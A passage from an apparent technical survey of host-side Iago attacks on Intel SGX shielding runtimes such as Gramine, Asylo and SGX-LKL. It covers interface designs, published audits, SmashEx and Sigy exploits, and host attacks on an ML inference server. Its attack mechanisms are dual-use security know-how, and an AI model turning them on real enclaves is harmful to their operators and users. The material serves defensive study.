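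Compilers often replace a call to a short function with the function's own code. Doing so here could create a double fetch of `usize`, with one read for the test and another for the copy. Kuvaiskii therefore marked the function so that the compiler must keep it separate. The call then puts the untrusted values in processor registers or on the enclave's stack before the tests begin.

The function accepts a length that is too small, since it cannot tell an honest short read from a false one.

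### The tag check and the result

Gramine copies the node into a bounce buffer, a temporary buffer inside the enclave for data entering or leaving it. It decrypts the node into a second buffer and compares its authentication tag with the one in the table. A truncated or altered node fails this check. So does a node from elsewhere in the file, because each contents node has its own random key. If the check fails, Gramine marks the whole file as corrupted, refuses all further operations on it, and returns the error code `EACCES` ("permission denied") to the program.

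If the tag matches, Gramine copies the 100 bytes to the program's buffer and returns 100. It calculates this count from the file position it has recorded and the file size, which it keeps in the encrypted part of the first node. The program never receives the host's count, so in this case it is safe even if it uses the result of `read` without checking it.

The table has its own key and tag, which are stored in the encrypted part of the first node, along with the path the file had when Gramine created it. When a program opens the file, Gramine rejects it if that path differs from the one requested. While the file is open, the top table stays in the enclave, so the host cannot restore an older version. This protection ends when the program closes the file. According to the documentation, last substantially updated in October 2024, a program cannot tell whether it has reopened an old version,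 and a fix was in progress.

### Trusted, encrypted and allowed files

Gramine makes the tag check only for files that the developer has marked as encrypted. The developer does this in the manifest, a signed text file that also sets the program's arguments, memory and other resources. Part of a manifest might look like this:

```toml
sgx.trusted_files = ["file:server", "file:libssl.so"]
sgx.allowed_files = ["file:status.txt"]
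fs.mounts = [
  { type = "encrypted", path = "/data",
    uri = "file:data", key_name = "_sgx_mrenclave" },
]
```

Trusted files are for code and fixed data. When the developer builds the enclave, a tool hashes these files and adds the hashes to the manifest. The program can read a trusted file only if it still matches its hash, and cannot write to it. The program can write to files in the encrypted directory, and Gramine encrypts whatever it writes there. In this example, only this exact enclave on this processor can obtain the key. A developer can also have a remote party send a key after attestation.

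Gramine does not check allowed files cryptographically. The bounded copy still prevents a false length from overflowing the buffer, but the host can put anything in the file. Gramine's developers warn against allowing any file that contains code or critical information. According to Gramine's *Releases*, a flaw fixed in version 1.6.2 left some trusted files unchecked as well. When a program created a child process, the child did not receive the hashes of trusted files that were already open, so those files in effect became allowed files.

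By default, Gramine refuses to open any file that the manifest does not list. With the setting `allow_all_but_log`, Gramine treats every unlisted file as allowed and only logs a warning. This setting is convenient for finding out which files a program uses before writing the final list. If someone leaves it on in a deployed service, the program may read its configuration from a file that the host has written.

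Another setting passes the program all of the host's environment variables, the named values that programs and libraries read when they start. One of them, `LD_PRELOAD`, specifies an extra library to load, so the host can use it to run code in the enclave. Under the default file policy, that library would have to be a file listed in the manifest, but under `allow_all_but_log` the host could supply its own. Gramine will not start if a developer passes every variable and blocks only the dangerous ones, because blocking known names gives no real security.

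A developer can also write an encryption key directly in the manifest for testing, which defeats the encryption if the host can read the manifest. Another option makes Gramine report success for a chosen system call without carrying it out, so the trusted runtime itself gives the program the kind of false result it is supposed to block. If that call is `futex`, which makes threads wait for one another, two threads may change the same data at once.

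Many of these options have "insecure" or "debug" in their names, but `allow_all_but_log` and `allowed_files` do not. The signature on the manifest shows only that the developer approved the settings, not that they are safe. A customer who relies on attestation therefore needs to examine the manifest as well as the program.

### Runtimes that forward calls

Panoply, a research runtime for SGX, leaves even the C library outside the enclave. This keeps the trusted code small, but every C library call becomes a request to the host. Priebe, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2019), in *SGX-LKL*, counted 302 such calls in Panoply's source code. Cui and colleagues report that Panoply sorts results into success or error codes, integers and larger structures, then checks the error codes and the ranges of some integers.

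Google's Asylo, a framework for writing enclave programs, forwards a subset of system calls and generates most of its checks from written rules. The rule for `read` limits the returned buffer to the number of bytes in the `count` argument, and a shared function copies at most that many bytes into the enclave. The same function enforces this kind of limit for many calls, so they don't each need separate code. Calls that don't fit the common form have handwritten code, which needs its own checks.

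Papers classify SCONE differently. Kowalczyk and colleagues call it a library OS, and Cui and colleagues group it with Haven and Graphene-SGX. But Priebe and colleagues describe a design that keeps a C library and a protective layer in the enclave and forwards the program's system calls to the host. By that description, SCONE belongs with Panoply and Asylo, although it forwards fewer requests than Panoply because many C library functions finish without a system call. SCONE also authenticates files in fixed-size chunks. Priebe and colleagues could not count its host calls because it is closed source.

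### Runtimes that do the work inside

Haven keeps its filesystem inside the enclave, so it requests only blocks of an encrypted disk image from the host. Baumann and colleagues tie the encryption of each block to its number, so the host cannot substitute another block. Haven's shield, the layer that checks the host's responses, rejects a byte count larger than the one it requested. It also has a list of acceptable error codes for each call, so the host cannot report a timeout for an operation that never times out. If a response fails these checks, Haven stops the whole program, whereas Gramine refuses further access to the corrupted file.

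Haven and Gramine both descend from Drawbridge, a Microsoft system that ran Windows programs on a library OS to protect the host from the program. Drawbridge's programs could make 40 different requests to the host, and Haven reduced this to 22. Gramine's *PAL host ABI* similarly requires a narrow interface that does not depend on any particular host system. Kowalczyk and colleagues report that it has fewer than 50 calls.

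Occlum, a library OS written mostly in Rust, differs from Gramine mainly in how it runs several processes. Gramine gives each process its own enclave, and the processes exchange encrypted messages through the host. Occlum puts all the processes in one address space and isolates them with processor features or checks added to the code. A program has to be recompiled for Occlum, but its processes can communicate without the host.

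SGX-LKL's design started with the host interface, which was limited to the requests an enclave could not do without. Everything else runs inside the enclave, using Linux's own code for files and networking. The interface has seven calls: two read and write disk blocks, two receive and send network packets, one waits for network activity, and the other two deliver hardware exceptions to the enclave and read the time.

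In SGX-LKL, a `read` call that needs data from the disk becomes `disk_read(offset, buf)`, which always transfers 4,096 bytes. The host has no length, file name, descriptor or memory address to falsify. The time is the only remaining value that the runtime cannot check either cryptographically or against a fixed set or range of valid answers.

Priebe and colleagues compared the interfaces of four runtimes by purpose:

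| Runtime | Files, network and other I/O | Events | Time | Threads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoply | 239 | 22 | 12 | 29 | 302 |
| Graphene-SGX | 29 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Haven | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| SGX-LKL | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Haven's total of 24 calls includes two that the host makes into the enclave. Cui and colleagues later counted 37 for Graphene-SGX. The number of calls is only a rough guide to the danger, because some results are much harder to check than others. The runtime can authenticate a block of data, but the meaning of a file size or a set of permissions depends on the call and on what happened before it.

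### What the protection costs

A small interface requires more trusted code. Haven's shield has 23,095 lines, but the Windows library OS above it has millions. Baumann and colleagues accept this because the customer chooses the library OS and can test it in advance. They assume it contains bugs but don't assume it is malicious. A malicious host can still exploit any of those bugs it can reach through the 22 calls.

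The library OS also has to reimplement the kernel's functions, and existing ones do so only partly. Kowalczyk and colleagues report that Gramine implements about 170 of roughly 360 Linux system calls, and Occlum 200 of 325. Gramine's developers deliberately omit some features that would add too much trusted code or that nobody can implement securely. SGX-LKL cannot run programs that create child processes. Gramine supports them but needs a separate enclave for each child, so with the enclave size set to 4 GB, running `ls` from a shell takes 8 GB of memory unless the processor supports enclaves that grow on demand.

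The slowdown depends on how much the runtime tries to hide. On real SGX hardware, Priebe and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.5× for SGX-LKL on a set of standard benchmarks. The overhead rose to 3.1× when SGX-LKL also made dummy calls and shuffled disk blocks to conceal the program's pattern of requests. Those added measures protect against side channels and have little to do with Iago attacks, so 1.5× is the better guide here. Even that figure includes the overhead of SGX itself, and the benchmarks were chosen to fit in SGX's limited memory.

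Leaving the enclave for each host call also takes time. Gramine has an option to avoid this by having helper threads outside the enclave make the system calls while the program's threads stay inside. This can shorten delays, but it uses more processor cores. For example, a single-threaded Redis server becomes five-threaded. Gramine's developers label the option insecure because the way it reads and writes memory outside the enclave exposes the enclave to two known processor vulnerabilities.

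### Which runtimes are still current

Gramine is still in development. Its developers released version 1.9 in June 2025 and dropped support for older SGX hardware and drivers (Gramine, 2025). They have archived the original Graphene repository, so results for Graphene-SGX describe code that has since changed. Haven remained a closed-source prototype, although Kowalczyk and colleagues report that Microsoft uses Drawbridge in its Azure cloud.

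Liu and colleagues also listed Occlum and Mystikos as under active development in early 2026. Their list did not include SGX-LKL, but its design is still useful because it shows how few requests an SGX enclave needs to make. Mystikos packs a program, its libraries and a filesystem into one encrypted image, and had implemented 95 Linux system calls when Kowalczyk and colleagues described it.

### Checking an answer or computing it

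These designs reflect a disagreement between Ports and Garfinkel, who wanted trusted code to verify the kernel's results, and Checkoway and Shacham, who doubted that verifying a result would be much easier than computing it. If Ports and Garfinkel are right, a runtime can forward most calls and add a small checker, but if the checker needs nearly all the information the kernel has, the runtime might as well do the kernel's work.

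File reads support Ports and Garfinkel's argument that checking the operating system's work can be simpler than doing it. The host needs a disk, a driver and a filesystem to produce a block of a file, but Gramine can verify the block with only the block's key and authentication tag. Locks also support the argument. Haven keeps the state of each lock in the enclave, so the host cannot grant the same lock to two threads at once. The host only suspends and wakes the processor threads.

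Memory management supports Checkoway and Shacham's argument, because checking that a new address doesn't overlap memory in use already requires a list of every region in use, and with that list, finding a free address takes little more work than checking one. Haven's shield therefore chooses addresses itself instead of leaving the choice to the host. It records which regions the program has reserved, which pages are accessible and their permissions, and uses this record to pick each new address. The host only supplies physical memory, and the shield uses the SGX instructions to confirm that the host has made the right change. The enclave's address range starts at zero so that the host cannot place data where a program's null pointer would point.

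It can be easier for a runtime to generate process numbers itself than to check the ones the host returns. Apache, for example, needed numbers that had never occurred before. If the host may choose any number, the runtime has to remember all the earlier ones to detect a repeat, whereas it can generate unique numbers with only a counter that goes up by one each time.

Checkoway and Shacham also asked whether a checker could ever work with a record of constant size. Gramine does this for the contents of its encrypted files. The top table can hold the keys and tags of 96 contents nodes and 32 further tables, each of which covers another 96 contents nodes and can have 32 tables below it. It covers 393,216 bytes directly, and the next level covers about 12.6 million more. Only the top table and the file's first node have to stay in the enclave, however large the file is. The host can store the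 other tables because Gramine can check each one against the table above it. However, a read from a large file may need several nodes from the host instead of one.

An SGX runtime can keep its whole list of memory regions in the enclave, because the processor protects enclave memory, including pages that the host has moved to disk. The list grows with the number of separate regions in use, but not with the number of calls, since the runtime can delete an entry when the program releases the memory. In principle, a runtime could instead keep one trusted hash inside and store the rest on the host. For each new region, the host would identify the neighbouring entries, much as the kernel does in InkTag, and prove that they were genuine. An SGX runtime has little reason to do this, because its list is already protected.

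Keeping a constant record is harder for results that depend on the program's whole state, such as the data it has attached to each connection. Gramine keeps such records as part of its normal operation. Of the six runtimes and enclave programs that Cui and colleagues reviewed, only Graphene-SGX protected programs against both the local and the stateful false results found with Emilia. None of the six checked for the invalid negative error codes that caused the static flaw in Redis, although that check needs no record.

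## Audits that found missing checks in shielding runtimes

Unlike the programmers of Redis or OpenSSH, the developers of shielding runtimes knew that the host might be malicious, but their code contained many of the same mistakes. Between 2019 and 2024, four audits each found exploitable flaws in at least half of the runtimes they examined. The two earlier audits dealt mostly with false values, such as lengths and addresses, while the later two dealt with false or badly timed events that the host sent to the enclave.

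A flaw in the runtime's own code is more serious than a missing check on a result that the runtime passes to the program, because the host can exploit the flaw even if the program is carefully written. A missing check matters only if the program then misuses the result.

### Eight runtimes reviewed by hand

In 2019, Van Bulck and colleagues read the source code of eight open-source runtimes. Six were for SGX: Graphene-SGX, SGX-LKL, Asylo, Fortanix's Rust EDP, Intel's SGX SDK and Microsoft's Open Enclave. The last two are development kits for writing new enclave programs. The other two were Keystone, for RISC-V processors, and Sancus, for small embedded devices.

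Van Bulck and colleagues assumed that the program in the enclave had no memory errors of its own and came from an ordinary compiler with no enclave support. The runtime therefore had to preserve every condition that such a program relies on. They found 35 places where a runtime failed to do this, with at least one in every runtime they audited.

"A Tale of Two Worlds" divided the runtime's work into two layers. When the enclave starts, the lower layer must put the processor's registers into the state that compiled code expects, and it must clear them when the enclave exits. The upper layer must check the pointers, lengths and buffers that the host supplies. The paper identified ten classes of flaw, including unchecked results from host calls, which Iago attacks usually exploit and which occurred in five of the eight runtimes.

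### Registers at entry and exit

When the host enters an SGX enclave, most registers still hold values the host chose. These values include the direction flag, which determines whether certain instructions work upwards or downwards through memory when they fill or copy a block. Compilers assume the flag is set to upwards at the start of every function. Intel's SDK did not reset it, so the host could enter the enclave with the flag set to downwards.

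Van Bulck and colleagues used this against code that the SDK generates to return data to the host. The code reserves a buffer in the enclave and fills it with zeros. With the flag reversed, the zeros went into the memory before the buffer, and the buffer kept whatever the enclave had last stored there. The enclave copied these old contents out to the host, then crashed when it tried to release the buffer. Open Enclave had the same flaw, though it crashed earlier. Graphene-SGX and Rust EDP both reset the flag.

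Graphene-SGX had a different flaw in its entry code. It relied on a number that the host had put in a register to determine whether the host was returning from a call, and did not check whether the thread had made one. The host could therefore "return" to a new thread that had made no call. The runtime would then load the stack pointer from an earlier call, and the data at that address would determine what the thread ran next. SGX-LKL and Sancus had similar flaws.

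An enclave can leave secrets in the registers when it exits. SGX-LKL saved its registers with a standard C function that restores them correctly later but does not clear them. Van Bulck and colleagues ran a small encryption program in SGX-LKL and read its AES keys from the registers after the enclave exited.

### Pointers, lengths and buffers

Programs often write out a large buffer by calling `write` repeatedly, moving a pointer forward by the byte count that each call returns. SGX-LKL and Keystone both passed this count to the program without checking it. When Van Bulck and colleagues made the host return a count larger than the program had requested under SGX-LKL, the pointer moved past the end of the buffer and the program wrote out the secret data stored there.

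Open Enclave's flaw was in its attestation code, which made the same host call twice. The first call returned the size of the attestation report so that the enclave could reserve a buffer. The second call filled the buffer but also returned a size, and the runtime passed this second size to the program. A host that reported a small size first and a large one second could make the program read beyond the buffer. In a test with Microsoft's example program, this leaked up to 10 kilobytes of the enclave's memory.

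Graphene-SGX and SGX-LKL also accepted the addresses of the program's start-up arguments without checking them. An attacker could replace an argument's address with the address of a secret inside the enclave. The program `echo`, which only prints its arguments, then printed the secret.

Rust EDP had a missing check even though Rust is a memory-safe language. It has a data type for pointers from outside the enclave, which checks each pointer before code can use it. But the check added the buffer's length to its starting address without accounting for the sum wrapping around. Rust can detect such overflows, but by default it does so only in debug builds.

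### The length that controlled a copy in Graphene-SGX

The clearest Iago vulnerability in the audit was in Graphene-SGX. After some host calls, the runtime copied the returned data into a buffer of fixed size in the enclave, and it used the host's result as the number of bytes to copy. In simplified form, the code was:

```c
len = call_host(host_buf);
memcpy(buf, host_buf, len);
```

If `buf` holds 256 bytes and the host reports a length of 1,000, the runtime writes 744 bytes past the end of the buffer. The host also chooses those bytes, because `host_buf` is outside the enclave. Van Bulck and colleagues demonstrated the flaw with `readdir`, which lists the files in a directory. Cui and colleagues describe it as a flaw in the handling of `read` and report that the developers patched it in April 2019. The length limit in `sgx_copy_to_enclave` now prevents this overflow.

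In other places Graphene-SGX did check the host's results, but the checks were wrong. When it accepted a network connection, the host returned the other machine's address in a small structure outside the enclave. The simplified check was:

```c
if (inside_enclave(ms->addr, len) || ms->addrlen > len)
    return DENIED;
copy(addr, ms->addr, ms->addrlen);
```

`ms` is the structure, `ms->addr` points to the data, and `len` is the space available. The first test rejects data that lies entirely inside the enclave, but it accepts data that starts one byte before the enclave and continues into it. The correct test accepts only data that lies entirely outside the enclave. Asylo contained the same error.

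The code also had a double fetch. It read `ms->addr` once for the check and again for the copy, and the host could replace it with the address of a secret between the two reads. Winning this race is much easier under SGX than in an ordinary race between two programs, because the host can interrupt the enclave after any instruction.

### A repair that introduced a new flaw

All the developers acknowledged the flaws. The audit led to five entries in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities, with two for Intel and three for Microsoft. Fortanix's flaw led to a patch in the Rust compiler. One repair also showed that developers can easily get these checks wrong.

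A string in C has no stored length and ends at the first zero byte. When the host passed a string to an enclave, code generated by Intel's SDK counted the bytes up to the zero and then checked that the whole string was outside the enclave. If the host gave an address inside the enclave, the check rejected it, but only after the code had counted through the enclave's secret memory. The host could interrupt the enclave after every instruction to see how many steps the count took, and so learn where the next zero byte was. Van Bulck and colleagues used this to recover a complete AES key after an average of 881 encryptions.

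They recommended that untrusted code count the string's length instead, so that the enclave could immediately check the range, copy the string in, and add a zero byte at the end. Intel did this. Microsoft's developers, whose code had a similar design, appear to have adopted the same repair but left out the final zero. A program in Open Enclave could then receive an unterminated string and read or overwrite the memory after it. The incomplete repair could therefore corrupt memory, whereas the original flaw leaked information through a side channel.

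Most of the runtimes only refused a call with a bad pointer, so an attacker could retry as often as necessary. Van Bulck and colleagues recommended that the enclave destroy its secrets or stop responding the first time it receives a pointer into its own memory, since an honest host would never send one.

### The 2021 review of runtimes and ported programs

Cui and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 17 runtimes and enclave programs for defences against the false results that Emilia had exposed. Almost all checked that new memory did not overlap memory already in use, which defends against the `malloc` attack from the original Iago paper. Far fewer had documentation that mentioned other false results. The documentation for Ryoan, SeCage and Glamdring claimed that they checked return values but did not specify the checks.

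Cui and colleagues then read the code of six systems. Three were general runtimes: Graphene-SGX, Asylo and Virtual Ghost, a research system that adds protective checks to a program during compilation. The other three were ported programs with their own code for calling the host: the database SGX-SQLite, the anonymity software SGX-Tor and the encryption library mbedtls-SGX.

Of the six systems, only Graphene-SGX fully covered the local class, and none covered the static class. The Virtual Ghost paper used `read` as an example of a call whose result needs checking, but Cui and colleagues found no such check in the system's code. Virtual Ghost also used lengths supplied by the host when copying data into protected memory, a mistake that Graphene-SGX had fixed.

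Results for the stateful class looked better, mainly because several systems did not forward the relevant calls. SGX-Tor, however, forwarded `epoll_wait`, and Cui and colleagues found a place where it used the returned data unsafely. They also found two unsafe uses of results from `read` and `readlink` in SGX-SQLite, so developers can port software to an enclave without finding its unsafe code.

### Two flaws in Asylo

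Running Emilia on an unmodified runtime would mostly have found errors in the untrusted part, which makes the system calls outside the enclave. The attacker already controls that part, so its errors don't matter. Cui and colleagues therefore modified Asylo's untrusted part to send false results into the enclave. The test is fair because a real attacker could make the same change.

The tests found two flaws, in `getsockopt` and `recvmsg`. Asylo handled both calls with handwritten code that lacked the length limit of its shared copying function. For `getsockopt`, which looks up a connection's settings, the important line was:

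```c
memcpy(optval, opt_received.data(), opt_received.size());
```

The program reserves the buffer `optval` and states its size in `optlen`. If it reserves 200 bytes and the host sends 1,000, the line copies all 1,000. The same overflow could happen with the sender's address in `recvmsg`, which receives a message from the network.

The flaw also made mistakes in the program more dangerous. Suppose the program then copies the setting into a second 200-byte buffer, using the length that the host returned. If the runtime had copied only 200 bytes into the enclave, the program would overflow the second buffer with whatever data followed the first buffer in memory, and the host could not easily control that data. Because Asylo copied everything, the host chose that data too.

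Google confirmed both flaws and fixed them by comparing the received size with the size the program had stated. It also added a check on the result of `read` in September 2020. When Cui and colleagues published their review, Asylo still did not check `readlink`, `write` or the data returned by `epoll_wait`. They did not count these gaps as vulnerabilities in Asylo, because the host could exploit them only through a program that misused the results.

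### SmashEx and exceptions at the wrong moment

An exception is an event that makes the processor stop a program, such as a division by zero or an access to memory that is not available. The operating system can let the program deal with the event by running a function called a handler. Under SGX, the host can interrupt an enclave at any time and then enter it again to run its handler. *SmashEx* uses this to take control of an enclave that checks its registers correctly, by interrupting it before the checks have finished:

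1. The enclave calls the host, and the host enters it again to return the result. At this moment the registers, including the stack pointer, still hold the host's values.
2. The host interrupts the enclave before the runtime can replace them. The processor saves the registers in the enclave's protected memory.
3. The host enters the enclave again and asks it to handle an exception. The runtime takes the stack pointer from the saved registers and writes details of the exception there. The host has therefore chosen where in the enclave this data goes, and it has also chosen some of the data.
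4. The handler finishes, and the enclave continues returning from the original call. It jumps to a saved address that the host has just overwritten.

From there, the host can use return-oriented programming. The attack needs neither a memory error in the program nor a false system call result. *SmashEx* traces it to a missing hardware feature. An ordinary operating system can briefly turn off interrupts during an operation that must not be interrupted, but an SGX enclave can only allow exception handling all the time or never.

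Cui, Yu and colleagues examined 14 runtimes and judged 10 vulnerable. They built working attacks for nine of these and relied on reading the code for the tenth, Enarx, which was unfinished. They attacked an OpenSSL program running on Intel's SDK and the download tool cURL running on Open Enclave. According to their 2021 poster, *Smashing SGX Enclaves Using Exceptions*, they notified Intel and Microsoft in May 2021, and both companies released patches in July.

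The four runtimes that resisted the attack made different trade-offs. Rust EDP and Alibaba's Inclavare did not let enclaves handle exceptions, so they could not support programs that depend on exception handling. Ratel ran its handler on a separate stack, but it could not handle a second exception during the first. Graphene-SGX checked whether the interruption had occurred during the entry code. If so, the handler carried out the remaining entry steps on the saved registers before doing anything else. This preserved full exception handling, but the developers had revised the design several times over three years.

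Randomizing the stack's address does not help much. Asylo moved its stack by a random amount of up to 2,048 bytes, and the attacker could fill 64 bytes with the chosen address, so a single attempt would succeed about 3% of the time (64/2,048). But the attacker can enter the enclave with a request that the runtime is sure to refuse, overwrite one location, and leave before anything crashes. By repeating this, the attacker can cover every possible position.

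### Sigy and false signals

Operating systems tell programs about exceptions by sending signals. They also deliver signals from users and other programs, such as a request for a server to reload its settings. In *SIGY* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2024), the host sends the enclave a signal for an event that never happened, and the enclave runs the handler for it.

One example is a Java program that keeps a running average and discards a new number if adding it causes an arithmetic error. The host sends the signal for an arithmetic error during each addition, so the program discards every number and the average stays at zero. The host changes the result without accessing the program's memory, even though the handler works correctly.

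Ahoi Attacks' page *Sigy* describes an attack on a Node.js web server running in an enclave. Node.js opens a debugging connection when it receives a signal called SIGUSR1, even if nobody enabled debugging. The researchers sent the server one such signal, connected to it with an ordinary Chrome browser, and read out its private key. In another test, they sent 240 false arithmetic errors to a Java program that was training a classifier, and the classifier's error rate rose from nearly 0% to 66%. They had changed the program to wait for each signal, which simplified the timing.

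They also attacked the web server Nginx, which reloads its settings when it receives SIGHUP. If an administrator has added a password check to the settings, the host can restore the old file and send a false SIGHUP, and the server no longer requires passwords. The test used SCONE with its file encryption switched off, and a runtime that detected old files would have prevented the attack.

### Why seven runtimes accepted false signals

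Sridhara and colleagues analysed 14 runtimes and found seven vulnerable, for several reasons. On the second version of SGX, when a hardware exception stops the enclave, the processor records its type in protected memory. If the host merely interrupts the enclave and claims that a division by zero occurred, Intel's SDK checks the record, finds no such exception and discards the claim. The first version of SGX keeps no such record, so the SDK cannot detect the attack.

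Gramine supported only signals for hardware exceptions, but it did not check the processor's exception record. Open Enclave, Asylo and the Teaclave SGX SDK did check it, but they also let threads in an enclave send signals to one another through the host. The processor's record does not identify the sender of these signals, so the runtimes could not distinguish a thread's signal from one that the host had faked.

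SCONE and EnclaveOS are closed-source, so Sridhara and colleagues tested them by running a program that registered a handler for every signal it could. Both runtimes delivered nearly all the signals the host sent.

In Occlum, a false signal from the host only crashed the program, and the successful attack used a signal from another process in the same enclave. The researchers counted this as a vulnerability because Occlum is designed for processes that do not trust one another. Mystikos also lets processes in an enclave send one another signals, but the researchers did not count this as a vulnerability because Mystikos assumes that the processes trust one another.

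The results for runtimes that both studies examined show how little one kind of protection says about another:

| Runtime | SmashEx (2021) | Sigy (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX SDK | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable on the second version of SGX |
| Open Enclave | Vulnerable | Vulnerable through signals between threads |
| Asylo | Vulnerable | Vulnerable through its added signal route |
| Gramine (formerly Graphene-SGX) | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable through false hardware exceptions |
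| Rust EDP | Not vulnerable; no exception handling | Not vulnerable; no signal handling |
| Enarx | Vulnerable, from reading the code | Not vulnerable; no signal handling |

According to the Ahoi Attacks page, the researchers informed all seven vendors between September 2023 and January 2024, and all acknowledged the issue. Gramine's developers patched it. The page advises users of the other six vendors' products to ask the vendor about a fix.

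A patch can deal with false hardware exceptions by checking the processor's record. For signals between threads, the sender could record each signal in the enclave's protected memory, and the receiver could ignore any signal not recorded there. Neither method works for signals meant to come from outside the enclave, such as an administrator's request to reload Nginx. Sridhara and colleagues see no defence for those and encourage runtime developers to remove the vulnerable interfaces. The alternative is to leave each programmer to decide when a handler is safe to run, which they argue is unreasonable for library OSs, whose purpose is to run existing programs unchanged.

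### Lower bounds and disputed responsibility

Cui and colleagues describe the results of their manual review as a lower bound, and the other audits' results are lower bounds too. A reviewer can show that a check is missing but can easily overlook a subtle error in an existing check. Van Bulck and colleagues could review only open-source code, so the 35 flaws they found don't cover closed-source products such as SCONE.

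Each of these audits looked for particular kinds of mistake, so a good result in one should not reassure users very much. Graphene-SGX had many of the flaws found in 2019, but it did best in Cui and colleagues' review and resisted SmashEx. Under its new name, however, it was vulnerable to Sigy, which exploits a kind of mistake that the earlier audits had not looked for.

Automated tools can examine more code than a human reviewer can. *COIN attacks*, a 2020 project mentioned by Cui and colleagues, uses symbolic execution to look for misused host results in enclave software. Symbolic execution treats the host's result as an unknown and works out what the program would do for each range of values. In principle this finds rare values that a fuzzer would miss, but the number of paths to follow grows very quickly in a large program. Liu and colleagues' TBouncer instead tests runtimes directly,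 much as the modified Emilia tested Asylo.

The number of flaws found also depends on what auditors consider the runtime's responsibility. None of the SGX runtimes in the 2019 audit cleared a processor flag that let the host detect when an enclave read data from an unaligned address, which can reveal part of a secret. Van Bulck and colleagues listed this as a flaw because software could easily prevent it, but they acknowledged that Intel's threat model for SGX excludes such side channels.

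Development kits leave other checks to the programmer. Intel's kit lets a programmer mark a pointer as `user_check`, which turns off the generated checks, for example to make a program faster. Google's developers used this option 14 times in Asylo, and Van Bulck and colleagues found that several of those pointers had no proper check. Programmers must also clear the gaps that a compiler leaves between the fields of a data structure, because an enclave that sends the structure to the host also sends any old secrets left in the gaps. A library OS can deal with these gaps once because its set of host calls is fixed, but users of a development kit define their own structures, which the kit's developers cannot know in advance.

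## A machine-learning model served from an enclave

Machine-learning services are common candidates for enclaves. Such a service loads a trained model, which consists mostly of weights (numbers adjusted during training), and uses it to classify images or produce text, a step called inference. The model's owner may want to keep the weights secret, the users want to keep their requests secret, and both need correct answers.

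Lee, Kuvaiskii and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple*, ran an unmodified program written with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on Graphene-SGX, now called Gramine. It starts and runs as follows:

1. The user encrypts the model and the input files with her own key and uploads them to the cloud provider's storage.
2. The provider starts the enclave, and Gramine loads the Python interpreter that the manifest names.
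3. The enclave opens a TLS connection to a key server on the user's own machine. The user checks that the processor is genuine and up to date and that the enclave contains the expected code.
4. The key server sends the enclave the file key.
5. Gramine decrypts the model and the input as PyTorch reads them. PyTorch computes the answer, and Gramine encrypts the output file with the same key.

A service that answers live requests would use network connections instead of the input and output files. The method also works for much larger models. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the language model Llama 2 with PyTorch under Gramine, and it was only about 5–6% slower than on the same machine without SGX.

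### The values that reach the program

According to Gramine's feature list, the runtime checks every reply from the host for correctness and consistency, using its own record of the program's state. That record can't confirm facts about the machine itself, and some protections depend on the manifest. The effects in this table are constructed examples, not reported attacks:

| Value from the host | What a false value could do | What Gramine does |
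|---|---|---|
| Command-line arguments | Start the server with another model | Accepts none from the host unless the manifest sets an option marked insecure |
| Shared libraries and Python modules | Run the host's code in the enclave | Checks the hash of each trusted file |
| Configuration and weight files | Change predictions, or run code | Checks trusted and encrypted files, but not allowed files |
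| Processor features | Slow the server or crash it | Lets the developer require a feature |
| Core counts and cache sizes | Slow the server, crash it, or corrupt memory in careless code | Can test only whether the numbers are plausible |
| Host name and name-server addresses | Send a connection to the wrong machine | Imports them only on request, and checks their format |
| Random seeds | Let the host predict random choices | Supplies random bytes from the processor |
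| Memory shared by worker processes | Disclose or change users' data | Leaves protection to the program |
| Cached compiled code | Run the host's code in the enclave | Depends on where the program keeps the cache |
| Network data | Disclose or change requests | Limits lengths, but leaves encryption to the program |

Small files need as much protection as the weights. Suppose a medical classifier outputs 0 or 1, and a configuration file maps these to "benign" and "malignant". If the developer encrypts the weights but marks the configuration as an allowed file, the host can swap the two words and reverse every diagnosis while the weights still pass every check.

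Even if the weights are encrypted, the host can restore an old version of the file after the program closes it. The service might then use last month's weights, which contained a fault the owner has since corrected. Trusted files avoid this problem because the manifest contains their hashes, but Gramine does not encrypt them, so they suit only weights that are already public. A server with secret weights could keep their expected hash in a trusted file and check the decrypted weights against it.

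The host can also falsely report that a file is missing. Python programs often try to import a fast module and use a slower one if the import fails, so a "no such file" error could change which code runs even though every file that loads is genuine. The manifest lists the trusted files, so a runtime could treat a missing one as an attack.

Random numbers are safe as long as the program gets them from Gramine. A program that takes its seed from the clock lets the host choose the seed, because the host controls the clock. This is worse for training than for inference, because some training programs add random noise so that nobody can recover one person's data from the finished model. In a hypothetical attack, a host that knows the seed could calculate the noise and subtract it.

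### Processor features and core counts

PyTorch contains several versions of its numerical routines and picks one to suit the processor. Programs normally use the CPUID instruction to check what the processor supports, but SGX does not allow it inside an enclave. The runtime therefore has to get this information from outside.

The features that matter most here are AVX, AVX-512 and AMX, sets of instructions that process many numbers at once. According to Gramine's manifest documentation, the default setting for all three is "unspecified". With that setting, Gramine's untrusted loader enables whichever ones it detects, and the enclave starts even if it detects none. A malicious host can therefore slow the model down by hiding AMX. Chrapek and colleagues cite figures that show AMX making language models two to six times faster. Hiding it might also change the model's answers very slightly,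 because a different routine may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

A developer can prevent this by marking the feature as required, so that the enclave does not start without it, but the service then runs on fewer machines. If the host instead causes the program to use a feature that the enclave has disabled, the processor stops the program with an illegal-instruction error.

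False sizes are more dangerous than false feature lists. A program can save the processor's extended registers to memory with one instruction, XSAVE, after checking how much space they need. *Trusted Platform Information*, enclaive's documentation for AMD's confidential virtual machines, notes that a hypervisor can cause a buffer overflow by understating this size. The same overflow is possible in an enclave. Suppose AVX-512 is in use and the registers take up 2,688 bytes, but the host reports 832, the correct figure for AVX alone. If the program allocates a buffer of the reported size, XSAVE writes 1,856 bytes past its end. The common C library saves registers this way the first time a program calls a function in a shared library, which PyTorch does often. A stateless check can prevent the overflow because the set of enabled features determines the size.

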